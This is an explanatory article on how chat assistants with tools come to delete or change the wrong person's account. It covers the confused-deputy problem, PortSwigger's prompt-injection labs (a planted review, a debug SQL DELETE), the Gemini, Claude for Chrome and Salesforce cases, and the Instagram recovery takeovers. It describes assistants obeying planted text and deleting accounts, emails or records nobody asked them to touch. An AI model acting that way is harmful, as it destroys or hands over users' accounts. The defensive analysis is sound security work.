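# Chat assistants that change or delete the wrong person's account: how unintended tool calls happen and how they are prevented

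## How a chat assistant comes to change or delete an account

A chat assistant is a program that answers messages in everyday language using a large language model, a statistical system trained on a large amount of text to produce more. A model by itself can only produce text, so companies connect it to tools, which are functions in their own software that can look up an order, issue a refund, or close an account. This setup suits customer service because customers often want only a small change to their own record.

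Some tools only read stored data, while a call to a tool that alters it is a state-changing action. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, point out that an assistant able to issue refunds and modify databases is changing a company's live records and no longer just generating text. A mistaken change can do more harm than a wrong sentence in a chat window, which a customer can ignore. A deleted account may be impossible to recover, and if an account's email address is changed, whoever reads mail at the new address can often request a password reset and log in.

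Chat assistants sometimes change or delete accounts whose owners never asked them to. Following one change from the customer's message to the database helps show how this happens.

### The path of a tool call

A hypothetical online shop has a chat assistant with two tools, `delete_account` and `edit_email`. The security company PortSwigger gives its students practice shops with very similar tools. A customer, Alice, has logged in and asks the assistant to change her email address to alice@new.example.

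Before Alice arrives, a developer writes a description of each tool: its name, a sentence on what it does, and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool takes and their types. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, explains that these descriptions go into the system message, the text that precedes the conversation. The model reads the descriptions as text but doesn't see the code behind the tools. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the company's model Claude receives only the schema and, later, the result. The model therefore can't see whether the code checks who may delete what.

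Alice's message goes to the model along with the tool descriptions. The model replies with a structured object, called a tool call, instead of prose. It contains the name `edit_email`, the argument `new_email` with the value alice@new.example, and an identifier that will later match the result to the request. Nothing in the shop has changed yet because, as Anthropic puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own."

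Ordinary software around the model now reads the object, finds the function with that name and runs it with those arguments. (For a few tools, such as web search, the model's provider runs the code on its own servers, but a shop runs its own account tools.) To change a row in the customer database, the function has to present a credential, which is a key or token that proves it has permission. The developer sets up the credential beforehand, and the model doesn't choose it.

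The function then returns a result, say "Email updated", and the software appends that text to the conversation and calls the model again. The model either writes an answer for Alice or emits another call, and the process repeats until it emits no more calls. OpenAI lets the developer choose the format of the result, since the model will interpret whatever string comes back. If the tool fetches product reviews, that string includes whatever strangers have typed, and the model interprets that text too.

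The schema offers some protection. In OpenAI's strict mode, calls reliably follow it, so the model won't pass a number where the tool expects text or invent an extra field. But a schema only constrains the format of a call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) gives the example of a payout tool that receives the value `acct_ATTACKER_999`. The value is well formed, and no type check can determine whether anyone has allowed money to go to that account.

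### Two ways to write the same tool

The developer of the shop's assistant chooses whether the tool takes the account from Alice's open session or as an argument. A session is the period in which a service treats a connection as belonging to one logged-in account.

```python
# Session form: the application supplies the session
def delete_account(session):
    db.delete(session.account_id)

def edit_email(session, new_email):
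    db.set_email(session.account_id, new_email)

# Argument form: the model supplies the account
def delete_account(account_id):
    db.delete(account_id)

def edit_email(account_id, new_email):
    db.set_email(account_id, new_email)
```

In the session form, the schema shown to the model leaves out the session. It lists `delete_account` with no arguments and `edit_email` with one, and the software supplies the session.

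| Tool | Left to the model in the session form | Left to the model in the argument form |
|---|---|---|
| `delete_account` | whether and when to call it | whether and when to call it, and on which account |
| `edit_email` | whether and when to call it, and the new address | whether and when to call it, the new address, and on which account |

The companies that publish tool-calling software favour the session form for this kind of value. OpenAI tells developers not to make the model fill in arguments they already know. In its example, if the application already has the order number from an earlier menu, `submit_refund()` should take no parameters and the code should pass the number. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools*, a guide to a widely used programming framework, warns that letting the model control the user ID may create a security risk. In OpenAI's *Context management*,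 the developer puts a user's name and ID into a context object that every tool function can read but the model never receives. Google's *Safety and Security for AI Agents* also separates arguments that the model sets from a "Tool Context" that the developer sets. None of this is experimental evidence, but the reasoning hardly needs an experiment, because text in the conversation can't alter a value that the model never supplies.

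Developers can have good reasons to pass the account to the tool as an argument. A help desk employee works on many customers' accounts from one session. A customer who has forgotten her password can't log in, so there's no session to take her account from. When a developer keeps the argument, the software can still compare it with the session before the tool runs. Google publishes sample code that blocks a call when the two user IDs differ.

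In the session form, a wrong `new_email` can't affect Bob's account, but it can still let someone else into Alice's. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) calls an argument "authority-bearing" if changing its value can change the call's principal (the party in whose name it acts), recipient, resource or execution authority. The recipient of an email is authority-bearing, while the subject line is content. `account_id` is plainly authority-bearing. `new_email` looks like content, a string to store in a field, but it is arguably authority-bearing too, because the shop sends password-reset links to that address.

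### Four roles in one call

The requester is the person whose message the assistant is answering. In Alice's case she wrote the instruction, the session is hers, and the target account, the one that the call would change, is hers as well. The credential may or may not be. It's easy to run these together because in the ordinary case they coincide, and every failure in this field begins with a call in which they don't:

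- who wrote the instruction that led to the call
- whose session the conversation belongs to
- whose credential the tool presents
- which account the call changes

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, similarly distinguishes four roles that may each belong to a different party: choosing an action, requesting the task, holding the credentials and receiving the request. Older web applications rarely had to consider separately who chose the action, because a customer who pressed the delete button had, unless tricked, chosen to delete. With an assistant, a model chooses the action based on how it interprets text.

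The tool's credential needs the most care because customers never see it. Google distinguishes two arrangements. The tool can act with the identity of the person using it, typically through a token produced by their login, so that the database allows only what that person could have done themselves. Or it can act with the assistant's own identity, a service account, which usually has access to many users' records. Google considers a service account simple to build and suitable where all users share the same level of access, but each of a shop's customers has rights over only their own account. With a service account, Google also advises keeping separate logs of who requested each change, since every change will otherwise appear to come from the assistant.

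Whether a mistaken call deletes the wrong account depends on both the credential and the form of the tool. Suppose the shop uses the argument form with a service account, and the model calls `delete_account` with Bob's number during Alice's session. The service account has rights over Bob's record, so the database deletes it. If the same tool used Alice's own token, the database would reject the call. If the shop kept the service account but used the session form, the call would not include Bob's number, so the credential's broad access would do no harm in this case, although a bug in the function could still affect any customer's record.

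### Who is asking, and may they?

Authentication is establishing who someone is, and authorization is deciding whether that person may perform a particular action on a particular account. Alice's password can confirm her identity, but it doesn't determine whether she may delete Bob's account. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because each fails in a different way, and they note that a program can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request.

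*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment that shows what can happen without authentication. A tester changed his display name to "Chris", the name of an AI agent's owner. The agent at first noticed the mismatch and referred him to the real owner. The tester then opened a new private channel under the same name, where the agent had no access to the earlier conversation. There it accepted the name as genuine and began to go along with privileged requests, such as shutting the system down. Anyone can type a display name, so it does not prove identity. An assistant that already has Alice's session from the shop's login does not need to judge from her messages whether she is Alice.

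*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents authorization as a graph. The points are users, tools, databases and the agent itself, and the arrows, which form a set *R*, are permissions. An arrow from Alice to her own account means that she may use it. There is no arrow from Alice to Bob's account, so she may not use his.

Indirect prompt injection usually refers to instructions placed in material that the model reads, such as a review or an email, which the model then follows as if the requester had given them. It works because the return leg described above puts the review's text in the same conversation as Alice's own words. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying failure to keep instructions separate from content "instruction boundary collapse".

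Instructions from outside can be legitimate, though. If Alice tells an assistant to follow a recipe on a website, she wants it to obey the instruction about oven temperature. Siu and colleagues therefore count something as an attack only if at least one instruction behind the action came from an unauthenticated source and the action doesn't serve the user's task. They write the second condition as *H*ₐ = 0, where *H*ₐ is an idealised judge that returns 1 for an action that serves the task and 0 for one that doesn't. They don't claim that anybody can build a perfect *H*ₐ, but it specifies what a defence would have to determine.

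One of Siu and colleagues' own examples shows how much depends on that judge. A user asks an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains a line telling the agent to pay with a particular card. Siu and colleagues call this a violation, since only the user should choose the card. But they also accept that paying by card serves the order, so *H*ₐ = 1, and their combined formula for a secure action allows an outside source whenever *H*ₐ = 1. The formula therefore permits the payment they call a violation. The shop has the same problem if Alice asks to change her email and a planted sentence supplies the address. Changing the email serves her task, but changing it to the planted address doesn't, so a definition is only useful here if it covers the tool's argument values as well as its name.

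### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Long before language models, users were getting programs to misuse authority that the users themselves lacked. The standard account is *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Norm Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory named SYSX. Users who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on the use of language features to a file in SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned this name and gave it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because of its license, and the debugging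 output replaced the billing information.

Hardy has trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody added the licence. Checking file names wouldn't have helped much, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, some might legitimately write to SYSX, and (SYSX)BILL wasn't the only sensitive file there. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and having "no way of expressing these intents" when it opened a file. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability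 for one of his own files, and he couldn't have given it one for the billing records because he had none.

The shop's assistant closely matches Hardy's story. Its service account corresponds to the home files licence, and `account_id` corresponds to the file name that a user may type. The session form resembles Hardy's remedy because the session both identifies Alice's account and establishes her right to it.

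Siu and colleagues turn the story into a condition on their graph. A confused deputy occurs when an agent acts on a resource and

(user, resource) ∉ *R*, but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

An agent is a confused deputy when it acts on a resource that it has the right to use but the user does not. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks to see everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access, answers. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a nearly identical definition but states explicitly that the deputy must act as a consequence of the user's request.

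Taken literally, both definitions are too broad. Tymshare's users had no right to write to the statistics file either, but the compiler wrote to it when they asked it to compile something, as the company intended. A shop's assistant that logs each conversation would also count as a confused deputy. The compiler went wrong with the billing file by using its own authority for the *user's* purpose, and the definition must include that condition to be useful.

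*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes a model's compliance with such a request partly to training, since developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever is giving the instruction. Usage of the term "confused deputy" varies. Mellafe Zuvic also applies it to injected instructions, and Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a variant of it. There's a case for this broader use, since a program misuses its authority either way. But the person at the keyboard may be the victim of an injection, while in Hardy's story that person caused the damage, and this difference greatly affects what a shop should check.

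### Sorting the cases

An account change can go wrong because the instruction didn't come from the requester or because the requester isn't allowed to make that change to that account. Either problem can occur without the other. Alice might ask for a change she has no right to make, or a stranger's review might trigger one that she has every right to make but didn't request. Both problems occur if a planted review leads the assistant to delete Bob's account during Alice's session, and fixing only one may then leave the other unsolved.

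A tool call can still go wrong when the answer to both questions is yes. Ameur and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send a summary to her manager, but the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The summary goes to the wrong people even though the directory is trustworthy and nobody has planted anything. The shop's assistant could similarly choose the `account_id` of another customer who shares Alice's surname.

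Three kinds of failure remain. In an injection, the assistant follows an instruction in text written by someone other than the requester, using the access it holds for the requester. In a confused-deputy case, as in the Instagram account takeovers of 2026, the requester asks the assistant to change another person's account, and it does. In a plain mistake, the requester asks for something permissible, but the assistant changes a different account or changes more than the requester asked for.

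## Instructions from a third party carried out in the victim's session

In PortSwigger's *Lab: Indirect prompt injection*, the student must delete the account of Carlos, a simulated customer who often asks an online shop's live chat about a leather jacket. The student never logs in as Carlos or speaks to the assistant in his name. The shop is fictional, but the chat uses a real language model, and PortSwigger warns that students may have to reword an attempt because the model's answers vary.

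### The practice shop, step by step

The student starts without logging in and asks the assistant which functions it can call. The assistant lists one that deletes accounts and one that edits their email addresses. The student asks it to delete "my account" and gets an error, which PortSwigger takes to mean that deletion probably requires a login. The deletion tool works as designed here, since without a session it has no account to delete.

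Next the student registers, logs in and asks the assistant to change the account's email address. The assistant does so without asking for a password or any other proof. PortSwigger infers that this tool and the deletion tool both act on whichever account is logged in, as the session form described above would. The login had already established who the student was, so this tool also did what its developer built it to do. A shop might reasonably require more proof before changing the address that receives its password-reset links, but this shop's developer chose not to.

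The student then asks about an umbrella. The product tool returns customers' reviews along with the description, and the assistant uses them in its answer. This is intended too, because shoppers want to know what other buyers thought. To test whether a review can influence the assistant, the student posts one that falsely claims the umbrella is out of stock. The next time the student asks, the assistant repeats the claim, but so far the review has caused nothing worse than a wrong answer.

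The student now replaces the false claim with an instruction to delete the customer's account, worded as if the customer had typed it in the chat. When the student next asks about the umbrella, the model deletes the student's own account. The student registers again and posts the same text as a review of the leather jacket. When Carlos asks about the jacket, the product tool returns the review, and the model calls the deletion tool in his session, which deletes his account.

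The review form accepted a review, the product tool returned it, and the deletion tool deleted the logged-in user's account. Only the model failed to do what the shop wanted, because it treated a stranger's review as a request from Carlos. But the developer had put strangers' text and a deletion tool into the same conversation and was relying on the model to distinguish that text from the user's requests every time. PortSwigger's accompanying tutorial, *Web LLM attacks*, says a well-integrated model can "understand" that it should ignore instructions in a web page or email, but it also describes how attackers get around that.

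### Why the permission check passes

Suppose the shop adds an explicit check that runs before the deletion tool. It compares the account in the session *s* with the account *a* that the call would delete:

allowed(*s*, *a*) = 1 if account(*s*) = *a*, and 0 otherwise.

When Carlos himself asks to close his account, *s* is his session and *a* is his account, so the check returns 1. When the planted review leads to the call, *s* and *a* are the same as before, so the check must return 1 again. A more elaborate rule won't help if it looks only at the session, the action and the account, because all three are the same in both cases. The cases differ in who wrote the instruction, which is not an input to the check.

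In Siu and colleagues' graph, an arrow runs from Carlos to his own account, so their condition for a confused deputy isn't met, even though somebody has plainly misused the assistant. Their definition of an attack does cover the case, because the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and deleting an account does nothing for a customer who asked about a jacket. To apply that definition, the shop would have to track where the text behind each call came from, which is much harder than comparing two account numbers. An ordinary log wouldn't settle the matter afterwards, because it would record that Carlos deleted his account while logged in, which would count against him if he said he never asked for the deletion.

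PortSwigger advises developers to require authentication for every call and to enforce access rules in the application, because the model can't be relied on to restrict its own actions. It says proper privilege control can mitigate indirect injection "to some extent". The practice shop appears to follow the advice on authentication, but the attack still deletes Carlos's account.

Tying the tool to the session limits the damage, because Carlos's question about a jacket can't delete Alice's account. The attacker can only choose a victim indirectly, by picking a product that the victim tends to ask about. If another customer asks about the jacket first, that customer's account is deleted instead. PortSwigger also recommends a confirmation step, because users may not know that the assistant is calling a tool for them. The permission check can't detect that Carlos never requested the deletion,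 but Carlos could refuse it at the confirmation step because he knows he only asked about a jacket.

### The comparison with cross-site request forgery

Web developers dealt with a similar problem long before chat assistants existed. When a customer logs in to a shop, the browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the session, and attaches it to later requests to that shop. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), Carlos is logged in to the shop and opens an unrelated web page, which makes his browser send the shop a request to delete his account. Because the browser attaches the cookie, the shop accepts the request as his, and the attacker doesn't need his password.

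*AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*, a PortSwigger tutorial on automated security testing, compares prompt injection to cross-site request forgery (CSRF). In both attacks, someone who can't perform a protected action tricks a more privileged actor into performing it. That actor is the victim's browser in CSRF and the program that the model controls in prompt injection. The comparison also holds for the permission check. In both cases Carlos's session is genuine, and the shop wrongly treats that as evidence that he wanted the action.

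This attack differs from cross-site request forgery in where the request starts. A forged request starts on another website, so a common defence is to put a secret value in the shop's own deletion form and reject any request that lacks it. A page on another site can't normally read that value. In PortSwigger's practice shop, the review containing the planted instruction is on the shop's own site, and the shop's own software calls the deletion tool. If the tool required a secret value, the software would supply it for the planted instruction just as it would for a real request from Carlos.

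A browser also follows fixed rules, so a CSRF attacker has to specify the whole request in advance but can then expect the same result each time. A model interprets text, so a planted instruction may fail for no obvious reason, as PortSwigger's students find out, but it can also leave details for the model to fill in, such as a record number that the model looks up before changing the record. A developer can therefore confirm that a form rejects requests without the secret value, but can't conclude from a model ignoring one planted instruction that it will ignore the next.

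A flaw in Anthropic's Chrome extension for Claude was much closer to the original CSRF. The extension lets Claude read and operate websites in the user's browser, including sites where the user is logged in. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that researchers at the security company Koi found a way for a malicious website to insert prompts into the extension without a click from the user. VPNCentral blames overly broad trust boundaries, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Anthropic had a specific opening to close, whereas the shop does not, because it wants the assistant to read reviews.

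### Deletion without a tool call, and without Carlos

In another PortSwigger lab, Carlos loses his account even though the assistant never calls a deletion tool. The flaw is in the chat window, which treats the assistant's answer as web page code instead of displaying it as plain text. This flaw, called insecure output handling, allows cross-site scripting, an attack in which someone else's code runs on a page of a site the victim trusts.

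The shop's review page is safe because it encodes each review, so the browser displays any code as ordinary characters. But the product tool also passes the review to the model, which repeats the code in its answer. The chat window doesn't encode the answer, so Carlos's browser runs the code, which opens his account page and submits the deletion form. The secret value that prevents CSRF wouldn't help, because the shop's genuine form already contains it.

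During an early test in this lab, the model's response warned the student that one of the reviews might contain harmful code, but the test code still ran because it appeared in the same chat window as the warning. Later, the model ignored account-deletion code presented on its own but reproduced it when it was placed inside an ordinary-sounding customer comment. Removing the assistant's deletion tool wouldn't have protected Carlos's account. The shop has to encode the assistant's answers the way it already encodes reviews.

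In a later group of labs, Carlos doesn't have to do anything. PortSwigger's *Lab: Exploiting AI agents to perform destructive actions* has an AI-powered scanner, a program that uses a language model to explore a website and look for security flaws. The scanner has Carlos's login so that it can examine pages that only logged-in users can see. The student has to use content that users post on the site to make the scanner delete Carlos's account.

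A scanner is arguably a harder case than a shopping assistant, because its work includes sending requests and trying a site's functions. A deletion stands out much less during a security test than after a question about a jacket. PortSwigger recommends giving scanners dedicated testing accounts with only the permissions that a test needs. With such an account, the planted text might still have caused a deletion, but of a test account rather than a customer's.

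In PortSwigger's *Lab: Exploiting AI agents to trigger secondary vulnerabilities*, the attack also deletes Carlos's account, this time through a flaw on the site's internal network. The scanner can reach machines there that an outsider can't. The deletion therefore depends on the scanner's place in the network, and no longer on Carlos's right to delete his own account. This resembles the case of Hardy's compiler, which could reach a file that its user couldn't.

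| Case | Who wrote the instruction or code | What gives access to the account | What sends the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos closes his own account | Carlos | Carlos's session | the assistant's tool call |
| Planted review, deletion tool | the reviewer | Carlos's session | the assistant's tool call |
| Planted review, unsafe chat window | the reviewer | Carlos's session | Carlos's browser |
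| Planted text, scanner with his login | whoever posted the text | Carlos's login | the scanner |
| Planted text, scanner on the internal network | whoever posted the text | the scanner's place in the network | the scanner |

### Planted instructions in deployed products

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) reports the same kind of failure in a product that people use, Google's Gemini assistant. The researchers tested it with a calendar invitation whose title contained an instruction to delete an event. When the user asked Gemini to read out the week's events, it also deleted one of them at random. Gemini's calendar component could both read and delete events, and the user was allowed to delete their own appointments, so the case is very close to that of Carlos.

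Nassi and colleagues ran all their experiments on their own accounts, so no outsider lost an appointment. They rate the impact of a deleted event as minor because the user can reschedule it, while an account takeover would count as critical on the same scale. Their "very likely" rating for the attack reflects how easy it is, based on factors such as the equipment and expertise required, not how often it happens. The attacker needed the victim's email address, and the victim's calendar settings had to let the invitation in.

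Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by requiring users to confirm more of the sensitive operations, handling suspicious links more strictly and adding a classifier, a program that tries to recognise and filter out malicious instructions. In its statement, Google calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on the live product. Google also reports that it reran the original prompts, with variations, and that its defences held. Nassi and colleagues estimate that their proposed defences would lower the risk of event deletion from medium to very low, but they based this on rescoring the attack on paper, without trying new attacks.

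Anthropic found a similar failure in its own browser extension before releasing it to 1,000 pilot users. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which an email posing as a request from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted as "mailbox hygiene". Claude, running in an autonomous mode in which it asks for fewer confirmations, deleted them without asking the user. Anthropic then changed the system prompt, blocked some categories of website and began testing classifiers. Claude now treats that email as phishing, and the share of successful test attacks fell by about half.

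In reports dated December 2025 and January 2026, Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* showed that, despite those defences, a planted email could lead to the takeover of the user's Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts. The user had only asked for a summary of recent emails. Anthropic closed the first report as "informative" and ruled the second ineligible for its disclosure programme, and Zenity Labs wrote that the weaknesses remained. Zenity sells security for AI agents and so has an interest in alarming findings, but Anthropic doesn't claim to have solved the problem. It says it has improved the extension's classifiers since the pilot, and still describes prompt injection on its help page as the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser.

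The closest match to the shop's `edit_email` tool is a demonstration against Einstein, the assistant in Salesforce's customer database. Einstein doesn't come with a tool that changes records, so Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* assumes a company that has added Salesforce's ready-made tool for updating contact details. As a precaution, Salesforce's software displayed tool results directly to the employee without the model reading them. But the results stayed in the conversation, and the model read them once the employee asked a follow-up question. Text planted in customer support requests then led Einstein to overwrite the contact details of the company's customers.

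The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes a version in which the new email addresses belonged to a domain the attacker controlled. An employee who maintains customer records is allowed to edit all of them, so the session doesn't limit the damage as it does in PortSwigger's shop, where one question can result in only one customer losing their account. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers found hundreds of Salesforce installations with the automation that lets in outside requests. These are not necessarily all vulnerable, since each would also need a tool that can change records. Salesforce told Zenity Labs that its engineers already knew about the problem but gave no date for a fix.

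The security company Straiker writes that, in its demonstration, an email made Perplexity's Comet browser move a user's Google Drive files to the trash, from which a user who notices in time can normally restore them. Press accounts can make the damage in these demonstrations sound more final than it was. The Hacker News (2025), for example, describes the email as able to wipe the user's entire Google Drive.

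Vendors and security researchers staged all of these cases, but attackers have begun planting such instructions too. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. This doesn't show that any assistant obeyed them. Such an email can change an account only if an assistant reads it, follows its instructions and has a tool that can make the change.

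## Requests to act on an account the requester does not own

Carlos also loses his account in *Exploiting LLM APIs with excessive agency*, another of PortSwigger's labs, but this time nobody plants a review and he never uses the chat. The student opens the shop's live chat and asks the assistant which tools it can call. One is the Debug SQL API, which runs commands on the shop's database in SQL, the standard language for reading and changing databases. The student asks what arguments the tool takes and learns that it accepts an entire command as a single string.

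The student then asks the assistant to run `SELECT * FROM users`, which returns a table of usernames and passwords that includes a user named carlos. Next, the student asks it to run `DELETE FROM users WHERE username='carlos'`. The model calls the tool, and the database deletes the account.

The student doesn't log in, pretend to be Carlos or invent a reason for the request. The shop has given its model more power than its job requires, a problem commonly called "excessive agency". A shop's chat has to look up products and perhaps a customer's own orders. The word "Debug" suggests that programmers wrote this tool for their own use. When `delete_account` takes the account as an argument, as described earlier, the model supplies only the account. With the Debug SQL API, the model also supplies the action, and the same command without its `WHERE` condition would delete every user.

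### Record numbers without an ownership check

Websites had a similar flaw long before anyone connected a language model to them. Suppose Alice logs in to a shop and opens her order at a web address that ends in `order=1041`. She changes the number to 1042, and the shop shows her Bob's order. Security engineers call this an insecure direct object reference or, where programs rather than people send the requests, broken object-level authorization. The shop may have checked that Alice was logged in, but it didn't compare the owner of the record *r* with the account in her session *s*:

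owner(*r*) = account(*s*).

Long random record numbers are harder to guess, but they don't replace this comparison, because people share links and forward emails that contain the numbers. The shop has to make the comparison every time it uses a record number from outside, because a single page or function that omits it can expose other customers' records.

The version of `delete_account` that takes `account_id` as an argument has the same flaw if it runs with a service account and nothing checks `account_id` against the session. Alice can then type Bob's number into the chat instead of the address bar, or she could give Bob's name and let the model look up the number. Customers can also use the model to reach a function that has no page or button on the site, if it's among the model's tools, though a developer might assume they can't.

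The Debug SQL API is harder to fix with an ownership check. The check needs a particular record, but a free-form command can specify one user, a pattern that matches many users, or no user at all. The shop would have to work out which rows each command would change before running it. It would be much simpler to replace the tool with a session-form tool for each task customers need.

Comparing the requested account with the one in the requester's session works only if the requester is logged in. A customer who has forgotten her password isn't, so an account recovery service needs other evidence that she owns the account before it lets her change the login details.

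### The Instagram recovery tool

Meta, which owns Instagram, gave an AI assistant part of the job of helping users recover their accounts. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reports that Meta announced the assistant in December 2025 and promised it would make account recovery "faster and simpler". Meta rolled it out in March 2026 with the ability to reset passwords.

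Users had good reason to want a better service. In March 2024, 41 attorneys general asked Meta to do more to protect people's accounts from scammers (National Association of Attorneys General, *A bipartisan coalition of 41 attorneys general call on Meta*). Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a security blog's complaint that recovering a valuable Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. Meta also presented its AI support as a protection against theft, claiming in its March announcement that the system can prevent a takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile (reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*, 2026).

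The fullest official account of what went wrong is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of June 5 to the attorney general of Nebraska. Meta describes High Touch Support as an AI-assisted tool for people who are locked out of their Instagram accounts. A user could ask it to email them a password reset link. The system was supposed to check that the address the user gave matched the one on the account, but it didn't do so properly and sent links to addresses that had no connection with the account.

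The missing rule is short. If *E*(*a*) is the set of email addresses on file for account *a*, the system may send a reset link for *a* to an address *e* only if

*e* ∈ *E*(*a*).

Suppose Alice is locked out of her account and asks for a password reset link at alice@old.example. The system checks that this is the address on file and sends her the link. If a stranger then asks for a link to Alice's account at his own address, the check should fail. Without the check, the system would send him the link, and he could use it to set a new password.

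According to Meta, the stranger could log in with the new password only if the owner hadn't turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof, such as a code from the owner's phone. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers who published the method said it failed against every account with a second factor. It infers that even codes sent by text message, the weakest second factor Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack. Engadget, however, relayed researchers' claims that accounts with two-factor authentication had been taken over too.

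### How the takeovers looked from outside

On May 31, instructions for taking over accounts began to spread through several channels on the messaging service Telegram. Krebs on Security describes a video posted there in which someone used a VPN to make their connection appear to come from near the account owner's usual home. The person requested a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the person reset the password.

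In Meta's letter, the system sends a link to an address that isn't on the account, but in the video, the assistant first adds the address to the account. The stranger's address then belongs to *E*(*a*), so a check that runs only before the reset would let him through. The system would also need a check before it adds the address. Meta doesn't mention adding an address, but the two descriptions may be of the same event, since a hacker watching the chat couldn't see what the software behind it stored.

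The Instagram accounts reportedly hacked this way included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and John Bentivegna, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) notes that Meta confirmed the hack of the White House account but disputed that the hackers used this method. Many of the hackers seem to have wanted the usernames more than the accounts' contents. Collectors pay for short names that early users claimed, and the hackers boasted of taking names with a total resale value of more than half a million dollars.

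### The dates, the count and the remedy

A form on the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) page dates the breach to April 17, 2026, and its discovery to May 31. It lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of whom live in Maine. Meta therefore took just over six weeks to find the flaw, and found it on the same day that the instructions spread on Telegram. This suggests that publicity, not Meta's own monitoring, led to the discovery, though Meta doesn't explain how it found the flaw.

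In the Nebraska letter, Meta counts 37 affected users in the state. Their passwords were reset through the tool, they didn't have two-factor authentication, and an unauthorized party had likely entered their accounts. Meta calls the 37 an upper bound because some owners may have used the tool themselves. The bug would have let an owner who had lost her old mailbox get a reset link at a new one, and Meta's records might not distinguish her from a thief.

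The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) also describes the national figure as an "upper bound", while this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, which first reported the count, gives it as "at least" 20,225. If Meta counted everyone as it counted Nebraskans, "upper bound" better describes the number of accounts that strangers entered. But the figure would then exclude anyone with two-factor authentication whose password a stranger reset without managing to log in.

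An intruder could have seen the account owner's email address, phone number, date of birth, posts, direct messages and activity history. Meta says it doesn't know what information, if any, the intruders looked at. Direct messages also contain what other people wrote to the owner, and the count doesn't include those people. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), addressed to affected users on June 12, adds that an intruder may have reached Facebook or Threads accounts connected to the Instagram account. It tells users they would have received an email or an in-app notification if this had happened.

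Meta says it turned off the tool on the day it identified the attacks and cancelled the reset links the tool had issued. This protected only people whose links nobody had used yet, so Meta also blocked access to every potentially affected account until someone authenticated, and told users to reset their passwords through channels it had verified. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said on June 1 that the company had resolved the issue, but The Next Web cites a TechCrunch report that more users lost their accounts the next day.

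On June 5 Meta said it would fix the bug before relaunching the tool, and it promised to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. By June 12 it was telling users it had fixed the bug. Meta doesn't say in either document whether the assistant is back in service, and it doesn't give the results of the review. According to the Maine form, Meta notified consumers on June 19 and didn't offer identity theft protection.

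### Disagreement over the cause

Meta writes in its letter that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and attributes the takeovers to a bug in "a separate code path". A spokesperson acknowledged to Gizmodo that some internal checks had failed but said "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself" (*Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*).

The planned repair fits this explanation. Meta said it would fix the authentication check at the start of Instagram's recovery process so that the system verifies the email address before it starts any reset. Ordinary software can do this check, and a web form that asked for a username and an email address would have sent out the same links if it had lacked the check.

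But Meta has an interest in clearing its AI product, and only Meta has described where the bug was. Its claim that the tool worked also depends on what counts as the tool. The claim may well be true if "the tool" means only the part that holds the conversation. But the recovery service as a whole was meant to return accounts to their owners, and it gave them to strangers. Meta's letter places the vulnerability in that whole service, which it calls "an AI-assisted account recovery system".

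Aiden Sinnott, a threat researcher at the security company Sophos, called the incident prompt injection, according to bzh.life's *Хакери зламали Instagram-акаунт Білого дому часів Обами через ШІ-помічника Meta* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on The Guardian. The article defines prompt injection as manipulating a chatbot into acting against its purpose, which is broad enough to include attacks by the person typing. Unlike the case in which a review caused Carlos to lose his account, this one involved no third party's text, so it could only be direct injection, in which the requester's own message overrides the developer's instructions.

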